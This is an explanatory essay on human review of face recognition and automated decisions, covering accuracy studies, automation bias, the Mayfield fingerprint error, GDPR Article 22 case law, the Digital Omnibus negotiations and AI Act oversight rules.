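Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) later compared more kinds of expert in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*. They used a 2018 proficiency test for forensic scientists that contained 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They also gave White's candidate lists to seven *super-recognisers*, people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. The scores in the right-hand column below measure how reliably each group rated pairs of the same person as more alike than pairs of different people. Guessing would score 50%.

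| Group | Right answers on candidate lists | Score on pairs of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Passport officers | 48.1% | not tested |
| Forensic examiners | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 76% | 88.0% |
| Neural networks | not tested | 87.6% |
| Forensic laboratory teams | not tested | 97.4% |

The untrained group in the right-hand column included 65 London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. The laboratory teams, which had two to seven people each, beat every other group.

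Examiners need time to use their skill. In another test, they did no better than students when they saw each pair for two seconds, but outperformed them when they had 30. Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the proficiency test, or about 26 minutes a pair. At that pace, thirty forms would take 13 hours. Super-recognisers took about an eighth of the time and were similarly accurate overall, but many of their errors were highly confident wrong answers of "same person", a mistake the examiners never made. Nearly a tenth of the examiners' answers were "inconclusive", an answer super-recognisers almost never gave.

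### Combining people with algorithms

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) compared people with four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017. Trained examiners did better as a group than untrained people, but individual accuracy in every group ranged from about 50% to 100%, according to UNSW (2018), an Australian university that took part in the study. UNSW's David White called this a problem because courts commonly hear from just one examiner. Averaging several examiners' judgements increased accuracy and reduced variability. Averaging one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's score was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements.

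These algorithms are now old. *Face masks and fake masks* reports that even within the experiment, accuracy rose from 68% for the oldest algorithm to 96% for the newest, and the NIST tests show how much the technology has improved since. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, notes that modern algorithms often outperform both untrained people and experts on good photographs, although some of their remaining errors are obvious to a human.

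In 2018, the best examiners and the best algorithm were about equally good at comparing faces, so it made sense to combine them. With a sharp photograph and current software, a detective's opinion of the same two faces probably adds less than it did then. It may add more when the image is too small or blurred for the software to handle well.

How human and machine judgements are combined also matters. Phillips and colleagues averaged judgements that people and algorithms had made separately, but in police work the reviewer normally sees the software's answer first. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people the answers of a simulated face recognition system while they compared faces. This made them more accurate, but they overruled many of the system's correct answers and never became as accurate as the system alone. Even when the system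 failed only on pairs that people normally find easy, participants often failed to correct it.

### What seeing the answer does

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a displayed answer changes a person's judgement. They asked 376 volunteers to compare 12 pairs of similar faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels did not indicate whether the faces matched.

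| Label | True matches accepted (H) | False matches accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell things apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

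Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means someone is better at telling true matches from false ones. A higher c means they require more resemblance before answering "same person". The labels clearly shifted c, while the differences in d′ were within the margin of error. Volunteers who saw "same person" apparently examined the faces as well as anyone else but accepted less resemblance as enough, so telling reviewers to concentrate harder may not help much.

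Distrusting the source of a label did not protect volunteers from its influence either. More of them said they distrusted identifications made by other people than those made by a computer, yet both kinds of label swayed them equally. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Howard's result suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much.

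Reviewers can be useful even when the machine's output sways them. In the earlier example of 1,000 police searches, a false positive rate of 5% produced 270 correct matches and about 37 wrong ones. If reviewers performed like the volunteers who saw "same person", they would confirm about 194 of the correct matches and 9 of the wrong ones. The share of matches that are correct would rise from 88% before review to 96% after it, but reviewers would let 76 culprits go.

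However, if the software always returned its top candidate, the same reviewers would confirm about 183 of the 730 wrong matches, and only 52% of confirmed matches would be correct. The real percentage would probably be lower, because software that searches millions of photographs will find closer lookalikes than the volunteers saw. Human review is therefore a poor substitute for a strict threshold.

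### The Mayfield error

A fingerprint case shows how several careful experts can repeat one mistake. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and circulated it through Interpol. The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates, one of them Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner wrongly concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner reviewed the match and agreed, as did a unit chief.

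The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes what followed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance but found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks. On 13 April it learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared his prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, without having asked the laboratory for its reasons, the FBI's examiners declared themselves "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed independent expert also attributed the print to him, but Spanish police had matched it to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

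Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so the computer had returned the nearest lookalikes, just as a face search does when the culprit is absent. Mayfield's print was extraordinarily close to Daoud's, with as many as ten points where ridges end or split lining up in both. The examiners then reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print to the murky one from Madrid, and saw further similarities that weren't there. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield at all, which they explained as a separate touch by another finger or another person.

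An international panel of fingerprint experts thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the verification. The inspectors found no compelling evidence of this, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without any FBI colleagues to please. But he was asked to review the FBI's identification, so he also knew the earlier conclusion. His error shows that independence from the FBI was not enough to prevent the mistake. We can't tell from it whether an examiner who didn't know the earlier conclusion would have erred, though the prints were similar enough that he might have.

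The likelihood ratio helps to explain why an informed verifier adds so little. A verifier's agreement is evidence only to the extent that she is more likely to agree with a correct identification than with a wrong one. Howard's volunteers accepted 70% of true matches and 19% of false ones when they saw no label, so their "yes" had a ratio of 3.7. When they saw the label "same person", the ratio fell to 2.9. Suppose a verifier trusts her colleague so much that she confirms 99% of his correct identifications and 90% of his wrong ones. Her agreement then has a ratio of only 1.1, so her signature adds almost nothing to his.

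The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended blind verification that included decoys, meaning pairs of prints that don't match. Without decoys, a verifier who receives only her colleagues' identifications can guess what they concluded. The inspectors also wanted examiners to record what they saw in the crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's, which makes it harder for the suspect's print to influence what they see.

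Other information about Mayfield made the error harder to correct. The examiners did not know his religion when they identified him. By the time of the Spanish report, they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the print had been matched to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

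### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

The scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). Such rules assume that people "are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making", but there is little evidence that they can. The presence of a human still reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms without showing that they work, and can avoid blame when someone is harmed. The Reno case fits this pattern, since the officer took full responsibility for Killinger's arrest.

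Wilson and colleagues support Green by citing a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and others. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy when the AI was better than the people and gained when it was not. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. This doesn't quite follow, because a detective with good software may do worse than the software alone and still do much better than she would alone.

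A defender of oversight can reply that the remedy is to improve human review, because many of these experiments tested hurried, untrained or indifferent people. Face examiners improve greatly when they have 30 seconds instead of two, and laboratory teams scored 97.4% on a test where novices scored 76.2%. Experts who do their own work show less automation bias than crowd workers do.

I think the reply refutes the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it leaves Green's complaint about the rules largely intact. Good review is slow and expensive, and a rule that only requires a human reviewer gives an agency no reason to pay for it. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) proposed relying on human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An agency would then have to test its reviewers before citing them as a safeguard. If they failed, it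 could improve the review or stop using the system instead of fully automating the decision.

### What a real review contains

If Marsh's local police force wants its review to catch the software's errors, the analyst who compares the faces should write down what she sees in the still before she looks at any candidates. She shouldn't know the software's scores or ranking, and she must be free to answer "none of these" or "inconclusive". She needs enough time, and she should have passed a test on images as poor as this one. If a colleague repeats the comparison, he shouldn't know her answer. The same applies to the two-person check that the AI Act requires for some biometric matches.

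The detective deciding whether to seek a warrant needs different information, including any independent evidence about Marsh. The analyst shouldn't see that evidence until she has finished, since facts about Mayfield's life made his examiners less willing to doubt themselves. The detective also needs to know how the search worked, including whether it used a threshold and how often such searches return the wrong person.

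A reviewer must be free to reject the system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, that their training include cases where it is wrong, and that overriding it not hurt their careers when managers measure how many cases staff get through. Rejecting a match should also take no more work than accepting it. If one click sends Marsh's name forward but clearing him requires a written report, tired officers will tend to send it forward.

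Finally, the force has to find out whether its reviewers catch errors. White and colleagues suggested slipping known matches into real candidate lists. The force could also plant known false matches, count how many its reviewers approve, and tell them the results. Anyone who regularly approves the planted errors should stop reviewing real cases until they improve.

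## When does the GDPR forbid a decision made by machine alone?

Article 22 of the GDPR requires only that a human has real influence on a serious decision. EU data protection law does not require reviewers to work blind or to have passed a test. An organisation may leave the decision to a machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if a law authorises it, or if that person has explicitly agreed.

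Police data has its own rules, so suppose that Daniel Marsh's bank compares the still from its camera with photographs of its customers. The bank's software returns Marsh's name and immediately freezes his account.

### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

France restricted such decisions in its data protection law of January 1978. A court assessing someone's behaviour could not base its decision, even in part, on automated processing that profiled the person. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Read literally, this rule also covered decisions that a clerk made personally but based only on the profile. The law also let people learn and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

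The European Commission took up the idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. It worried that people would lose any influence over large institutions that judged them by their "data shadow" alone. In a revised draft two years later, it added that a human decision-maker may give a computer's answer too much weight because the answer looks objective, a tendency researchers now call automation bias.

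Article 15 of the 1995 Directive gave everyone the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied only if the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and it had exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised. Each country had to write the rule into its own law, and few people relied on it.

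The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Article 22 drops the Directive's reference to evaluating personal aspects but expressly includes *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. It also adds an exception for explicit consent. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks the rule up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

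### What the rule covers

Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The preamble consists of numbered *recitals*, which help courts interpret the articles but are not binding.

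The Article 29 Working Party explained the required effects in guidelines finalised in February 2018. Cancelling a contract or denying a benefit has a legal effect. A decision has a similarly significant effect if it could seriously change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, for example by denying them credit, a job or a university place. Targeted advertising usually doesn't have such an effect, but the regulators thought it might if a company repeatedly showed advertisements for high-interest loans to people it knew were in financial difficulty.

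Marsh's frozen account meets all three conditions. The software decided, no employee looked at the case, and he can't pay his rent.

### Exceptions and safeguards

| Exception | What the organisation must show | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a right to contest the decision |
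| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision | Suitable measures, which that law must lay down |
| Explicit consent | The person expressly agreed to it | The same as for a contract |

Much depends on what counts as "necessary". The Working Party thought automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one post might need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with forty applicants would struggle to justify doing the same.

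Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, so it is a weak basis where one side holds most of the power, such as an employer over its staff. A law that authorises automated decisions can be much more useful to an organisation, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose.

The human intervention in the table comes after the machine has decided, so Marsh's account might stay frozen while an employee reconsiders it.

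Even when an exception applies, an automated decision may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation must also have suitable safeguards in place.

Sensitive data includes biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone, so it covers the template that face recognition software makes from a photograph. Marsh's bank therefore can't justify the freeze as necessary for its contract with him. The freeze is illegal without his explicit consent or a suitable law. If the software had reacted to unusual payments instead of his face, the bank would have had a better chance of relying on the contract.

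### When a score is already a decision

Lawyers have long worried about the word "solely", according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. If one click by an employee were enough to exempt a decision, any organisation could easily avoid Article 22.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with part of this problem in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates a *probability value*, a prediction of how likely someone is to repay, and sells it to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong.

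SCHUFA gave OQ her score and described its method in general terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the authority to court.

SCHUFA had reason to be confident. In a 2014 case about the agency, Germany's highest civil court had treated SCHUFA's scoring formula as a trade secret. The court had also held that no automated decision takes place when a score is merely the basis for a human's later decision.

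The CJEU disagreed about the score, holding that calculating one is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA calculated the score by profiling, without human involvement. As for the effect on OQ, Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

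The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection that could leave OQ without an explanation of her score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might have to explain it, but usually couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

After SCHUFA, Article 22 can apply to a company that produces scores even if an employee of its customer makes the final decision. Whether it applies depends on how far the score determines the outcome, so the court did not need to find that the lender's staff were careless. Even an employee who reads every file may draw strongly on a score, perhaps because the score is usually right and the file contains little else.

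The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender counts as drawing strongly on it, and it took the finding about "almost all cases" from the German court that had referred the dispute. If a lender approves many applicants with low scores after looking at their income and savings, the score is probably only one factor among several. An agency may therefore be making automated decisions for one customer and not for another, even though it sends both the same score. The agency needs to know how its customers use its scores, but they may not want to tell it.

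The CJEU also left the German court to determine whether a German law on credit scoring could provide the authorisation that Article 22 requires, so classifying the score as a decision did not by itself make it illegal.

### What explanation is owed

People need to know roughly how a score was produced to contest it, so Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The CJEU established what this means in practice in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025).

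A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its decision adequately. CK then tried to enforce that ruling, and the court handling the enforcement asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

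The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog that quotes the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because most people could not use either to challenge a decision. A company also cannot refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complicated.

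The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might have told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. This would let her correct an error in her address history, or argue that how long she has lived somewhere has little to do with whether she can pay €10 a month. It would not tell her whether the model predicts well, since even a useless model can produce such a clear statement.

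Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU held that a company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't settle the question in advance like this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

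This falls short of full transparency, but the company that wants to keep the information secret no longer decides whether it can. OQ had faced the same obstacle when SCHUFA refused to disclose its weightings.

### When is a human really involved?

Because the right to this explanation is tied to Article 22, an organisation has a strong reason to argue that a human made the decision. Under the Working Party's guidelines, an employee who routinely applies the software's result does not count as human involvement. A reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. In the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for such systems, organisations should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage.

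The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas to taxi platforms in April 2023. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which Uber's systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud and Uber deactivated their accounts. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that specialist staff had reviewed the flags, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

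The appeal court sided with three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard their side before deactivating them, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The review therefore seemed little more than symbolic. Uber had to prove that the human involvement was real, which matters because the drivers could not know what happened inside its review team.

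In related cases, drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola wanted to know how the platforms' systems allocated rides, set fares and rated them. The court ordered both companies to disclose personal data and explain certain automated systems. In Ola's case, these included one that scored the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Such systems can strongly affect what a driver earns, even if they don't dismiss anyone.

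Now suppose a case that the ban doesn't cover. Marsh's bank uses software that flags unusual payments, and an analyst, Ms Okafor, opens the flag before anything happens to his account. She can see the payments, his history and the reason for the flag. She phones Marsh, who can't explain two transfers to a company he says he has never heard of. She can release the account without asking anyone, and has done so for other customers that week, but she decides to freeze it.

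| | Uber's deactivations | Ms Okafor's freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Uber did not show that reviewers had it | She can release the account, and sometimes does |
| Information | Uber did not show that reviewers had enough | She sees the payments, the history and the reason for the flag |
| The person's side | Uber did not hear the drivers | She phones Marsh first |
| Does Article 22 apply? | Yes, for three of the four drivers | No |

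A reviewer can pass the legal test and still make a wrong decision, because the test concerns her power, knowledge and attention, not how many errors she catches. The Australian passport officers who did barely better than untrained people would probably pass, since they knew the work and were free to reject any face.

The test does not strictly require a phone call to the person either. The GDPR guarantees people a chance to respond after an automated decision, not before a decision made by a human. But an organisation that never asks for the person's account will find it harder to show that its reviewer considered everything relevant.

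Under SCHUFA, the flag in Ms Okafor's case may itself be an automated decision if it comes from an outside company and the bank's analysts freeze nearly every account that company flags. The decision would then be the company's, however carefully each analyst works.

### A ban, or a right to object?

Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to" an automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this forbids such decisions or only lets people object to them. If it were a right to object, Marsh's bank could freeze thousands of accounts automatically and would have to involve a human only for customers who complained.

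The article's wording and its position in the GDPR, directly after the general right to object to data processing, support reading it as a right to object rather than a ban. The EU's legislators used explicit language for bans elsewhere. The GDPR states that processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and the directive on police data uses similar language for automated decisions. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni made a similar argument in 2021.

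The exceptions, however, suggest that the rule protects people whether or not they object. An exception for people who have explicitly consented would be odd if the rule protected only those who object. People who fall under the contract exception can also demand human intervention and contest the result, so the exception would make little difference if everyone else could only demand human intervention too. In practice, many people also don't know that software decided their case, so they can't object to it.

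The Working Party treated Article 22 as a ban, and the CJEU agreed in SCHUFA. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the court called it a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. The court arguably didn't need to decide this, since OQ had complained, but its statement is clear and national courts are unlikely to ignore it. Marsh's bank therefore breaks the law when it freezes his account, and a regulator can act even if he never finds out why his card stopped working.

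### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as simplifying EU digital laws. The proposed Article 22 stated that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applied. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this changed a prohibition with exceptions into a conditional permission.

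The two wordings are logically much the same, because permitting something only under three conditions forbids it in all other cases. The new wording would even have removed the old argument that people must object first. EDRi's concern is still reasonable, since courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might interpret the conditions of a permission more broadly.

The change to the contract exception was more important. The Commission wanted an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. At present, as Turki explains, people can argue that automation wasn't necessary because an equally effective human alternative was available. Without that argument, it is unclear what "necessary" would still exclude. A lender always has to make a decision before it grants a loan. If companies had to show only that a decision was necessary,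 not that automating it was, the exception could cover most decisions they make about their customers.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. In February 2026, the Council's presidency circulated a compromise text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed that the text appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the presidency wanted to preserve "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

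The same note shows that part of the Commission's idea survived in recital 38, which says an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The recital remained in a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A recital can't override an article, but judges often consult recitals to interpret vague words such as "necessary". The Council's drafts therefore kept the ban but made one of its exceptions easier to use.

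Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the Commission's proposal to past disputes between workers and companies. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. This seems right, but Uber would not necessarily have won, because the contract exception comes with a right to human intervention and a chance to respond. Uber had not heard the three drivers who won their cases before it deactivated them.

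Platform workers also have a separate protection that bank customers like Marsh lack. A 2024 EU directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close their accounts, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

The Commission's proposal could also make it harder to find out how an automated decision was made. It would let organisations refuse people's requests for personal data if they were made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Uber and Ola drivers used such requests to obtain information that became important to their claims. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) instead refers to requests made with an "abusive intention", which is harder to allege against a driver who wants to know why he lost his account.

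White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, and in mid-November it was still debating the package. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers over 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and the privacy of electronic communications. National leaders had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Until an agreement is reached, Article 22 applies in its original wording, and an organisation relying on the contract exception must still be ready to explain why a human could not have made the decision.

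## What does EU law require before authorities act on a match?

If detectives in an EU country search a face database for the man in the still, the Law Enforcement Directive forbids them to act against Daniel Marsh based solely on the software's result unless a law permits it. Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects him from automated decisions by his bank, doesn't apply to the police here. For airline passenger data, the EU's highest court also requires an official to review every hit before anyone acts on it. The AI Act adds stricter rules for face recognition, but the one that fits Marsh's case doesn't apply until December 2027, and may not apply until August 2030 to software that police already use.

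### The rule for police data

Article 11 of the directive (*Automated individual decision-making*) is the counterpart to Article 22. It requires every member state to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A directive is addressed to governments, so Marsh would normally rely on the national law that implements it.

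| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects covered | Any legal effect, or a similarly significant one | An adverse legal effect, or a significant one |
| Exceptions | Contract, law or explicit consent | Law only |
| Safeguards if a law authorises the decision | Suitable measures | Appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention |
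| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Suitable safeguards |

Police can't rely on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, which makes sense because a suspect could hardly refuse consent freely. But a law that includes safeguards can authorise one, and, as under the GDPR, human intervention may come after the decision.

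Article 11 is also more lenient about sensitive data such as face templates. Its one stricter rule bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, even if a human makes the final decision.

### Every hit needs a person

Airlines keep a *passenger name record* for each booking, which includes the itinerary, contact details and means of payment. The EU and Canada negotiated an agreement to send these records to Canada, where software would screen passengers before they landed. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found parts of the draft agreement incompatible with fundamental rights.

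The draft already barred Canada from relying solely on automated processing to make decisions that seriously harmed a passenger. The court interpreted this as requiring a person to re-examine every positive result individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities took any measure against the passenger. It reasoned that some results were bound to be wrong because the software applied general criteria to unverified data.

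In the year to March 2015, Canada's processing of such records contributed to the arrest of 178 people among 28 million travellers. The court mentioned the arrests as a sign that the screening served its purpose, but they also show how rare real targets are. If the software had wrongly flagged only one traveller in a thousand, it would have flagged about 28,000 innocent people to find those 178, and over 99% of its flags would have been wrong.

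The EU has a similar system. Under a 2016 directive, a passenger information unit in each country checks travellers against police databases and pre-determined criteria for identifying terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the systems identified were false positives. The reviewers clearly didn't approve every match. The figure includes only the errors they caught, so the true share may have been higher.

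The court also held that governments must give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the result isn't discriminatory, and the unit must document the review. If reviewers find nothing that amounts to reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the name on. Police who receive a name must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's result.

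Reasonable suspicion is a substantive test, which Article 22 lacks. Even after a thorough review, a reviewer with full authority must drop a hit if there is nothing suspicious about the passenger. But the court didn't require evidence from outside the system. If a passenger's name and date of birth match those of a wanted person, that may be enough.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The units can't use machine learning that changes those criteria or their weights without human involvement. The court added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged someone, the review may be pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result. The same concern applies to face recognition software, since nobody can fully explain why a neural network gave Marsh and the man in the still similar templates. But a reviewer can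 check a face match by comparing the two faces herself, and she has no similar way to check an opaque risk score.

Finally, passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't have to reveal the criteria at that stage. Once a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to do the same, unless state security is at stake. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observed that these requirements seem to imply a duty to tell people about confirmed hits, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly contained. Without such a duty, a traveller stopped at the airport may never learn that software selected her.

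Both rulings rest on the rights to privacy and data protection, so courts may well apply their reasoning to other police software. A court might accept a lighter review for face searches, because these usually begin with a crime, whereas the rulings concerned screening everyone on a flight without prior suspicion. But the rulings required individual review because automated results are sometimes wrong, which also applies to face matches.

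### Live face recognition

The AI Act has specific rules for *remote biometric identification*, which means finding out who people are by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. These rules don't cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is who she claims to be.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live ("real-time") identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for three purposes:

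- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or physical safety
- finding or identifying suspects in 16 categories of crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Cheque fraud is not on the list. Even for the listed purposes, police need a national law that allows the practice, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

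Article 5(3) of the AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also prohibits basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of a live system. The Law Enforcement Directive lets national law authorise such decisions, but the AI Act has no such exception.

Suppose a camera at a railway station alerts officers to a murder suspect. Arresting him on the alert alone would break the rule. It is less clear whether they may stop him and ask for his papers, because the Act doesn't define "adverse legal effect". The Article 29 Working Party read the same phrase in the directive broadly enough to include closer surveillance.

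The border between live and recorded identification is also uncertain. A system is live if it captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay", and the definition includes short delays so that police can't avoid the much stricter rules for live systems by waiting a few minutes. The Act doesn't specify how long a delay must be to count as significant.

### Searching recordings

A search with a still from a bank camera counts as *post-remote* identification. Under Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, police may run such searches for any offence, but they may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a missing person. They must record each use in the police file and submit annual reports to the regulators.

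When police use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a court, or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Police don't need authorisation for the "initial identification" of a possible suspect if it is based on objective, checkable facts about the crime itself.

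Marsh's case falls under this exception because the camera recorded a man cashing a forged cheque and the police wanted to know who he was. If they had already suspected Marsh and wanted to find him in footage from railway stations, they would have needed authorisation.

The exception is practical because a judge could add little before police have a name. There is no suspect whose interests she could weigh, and the crime itself justifies the search. But the exception also removes the outside check where a false match does the most harm. Police who search for a known suspect already have some reason to suspect him, whereas after an initial identification the match may be the only evidence connecting the person to the crime.

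Marsh therefore depends on another sentence in Article 26(10), which bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of such a system. The ban applies whether or not the search needed authorisation.

### What overseers must be able to do

The Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, along with many systems for policing, migration, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14(4) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in such a way that the people who oversee them can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

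- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Marsh's detective should therefore learn how to read a similarity score and how often the software returns the wrong people.

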